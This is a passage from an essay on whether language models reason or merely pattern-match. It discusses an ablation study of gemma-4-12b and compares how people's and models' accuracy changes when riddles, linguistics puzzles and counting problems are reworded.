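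Studdiford and Lupyan then examined which parts of gemma-4-12b made it answer as people do. They found some components that responded mainly to details, such as whether the object north of Ali was a painting or a mountain, and others that responded to the relation, such as north or south. Disabling the first group made the model's answers much less like people's, while disabling the second had a smaller effect than disabling components at random. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. The experiment supports this more directly for the model than for people, because they did not examine people's brains.

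Some of the human "errors" may also be reasonable readings. If a story mentions stew and then says that Ali turns on the stove, a listener will assume that Ali is heating the stew. The listener has added a fact that the story doesn't state, just as a solver who leaves out the five small kiwis has added one to that problem. People are also more likely to heat stew than coffee on a stove, so the two are not interchangeable. These scenarios show that content affects people's answers, but they are weaker evidence that people reason differently about the same problem.

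An obvious reply is that human failings do not excuse a model. A calculator that fails to carry a digit is faulty even though people make the same mistake. Someone who uses a model to write payroll software needs it to work with salaries as well as plain numbers, even if problems told as stories about monsters sometimes confuse people.

This reply is right about reliability, but the argument from falling accuracy is about how a model produces its answers. If people still count as reasoners when they make mistakes because a problem is presented differently, the same kind of mistake cannot show that a model does not reason. One could consistently hold that people are not reasoning in those cases either, but then pattern matching would no longer distinguish models from people.

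A more defensible premise is that a change of presentation should not affect a competent solver much more than it affects people who can solve the original. Researchers can test this by giving people the same rewrites. With the altered riddles, people's accuracy rose by 30 points while the models' fell by 34, so the models' drop is hard to attribute to a weakness they share with people. With the re-lettered linguistics problems, the reasoning models lost about as much accuracy as people did. The salary version of the pair-counting problem has not been tested on people in this way, but anyone who can count pairs of numbers would probably find pairs of salaries just as easy. If a model repeatedly failed on the salaries, people's difficulty with some versions of the Tower of Hanoi would therefore do little to excuse it.
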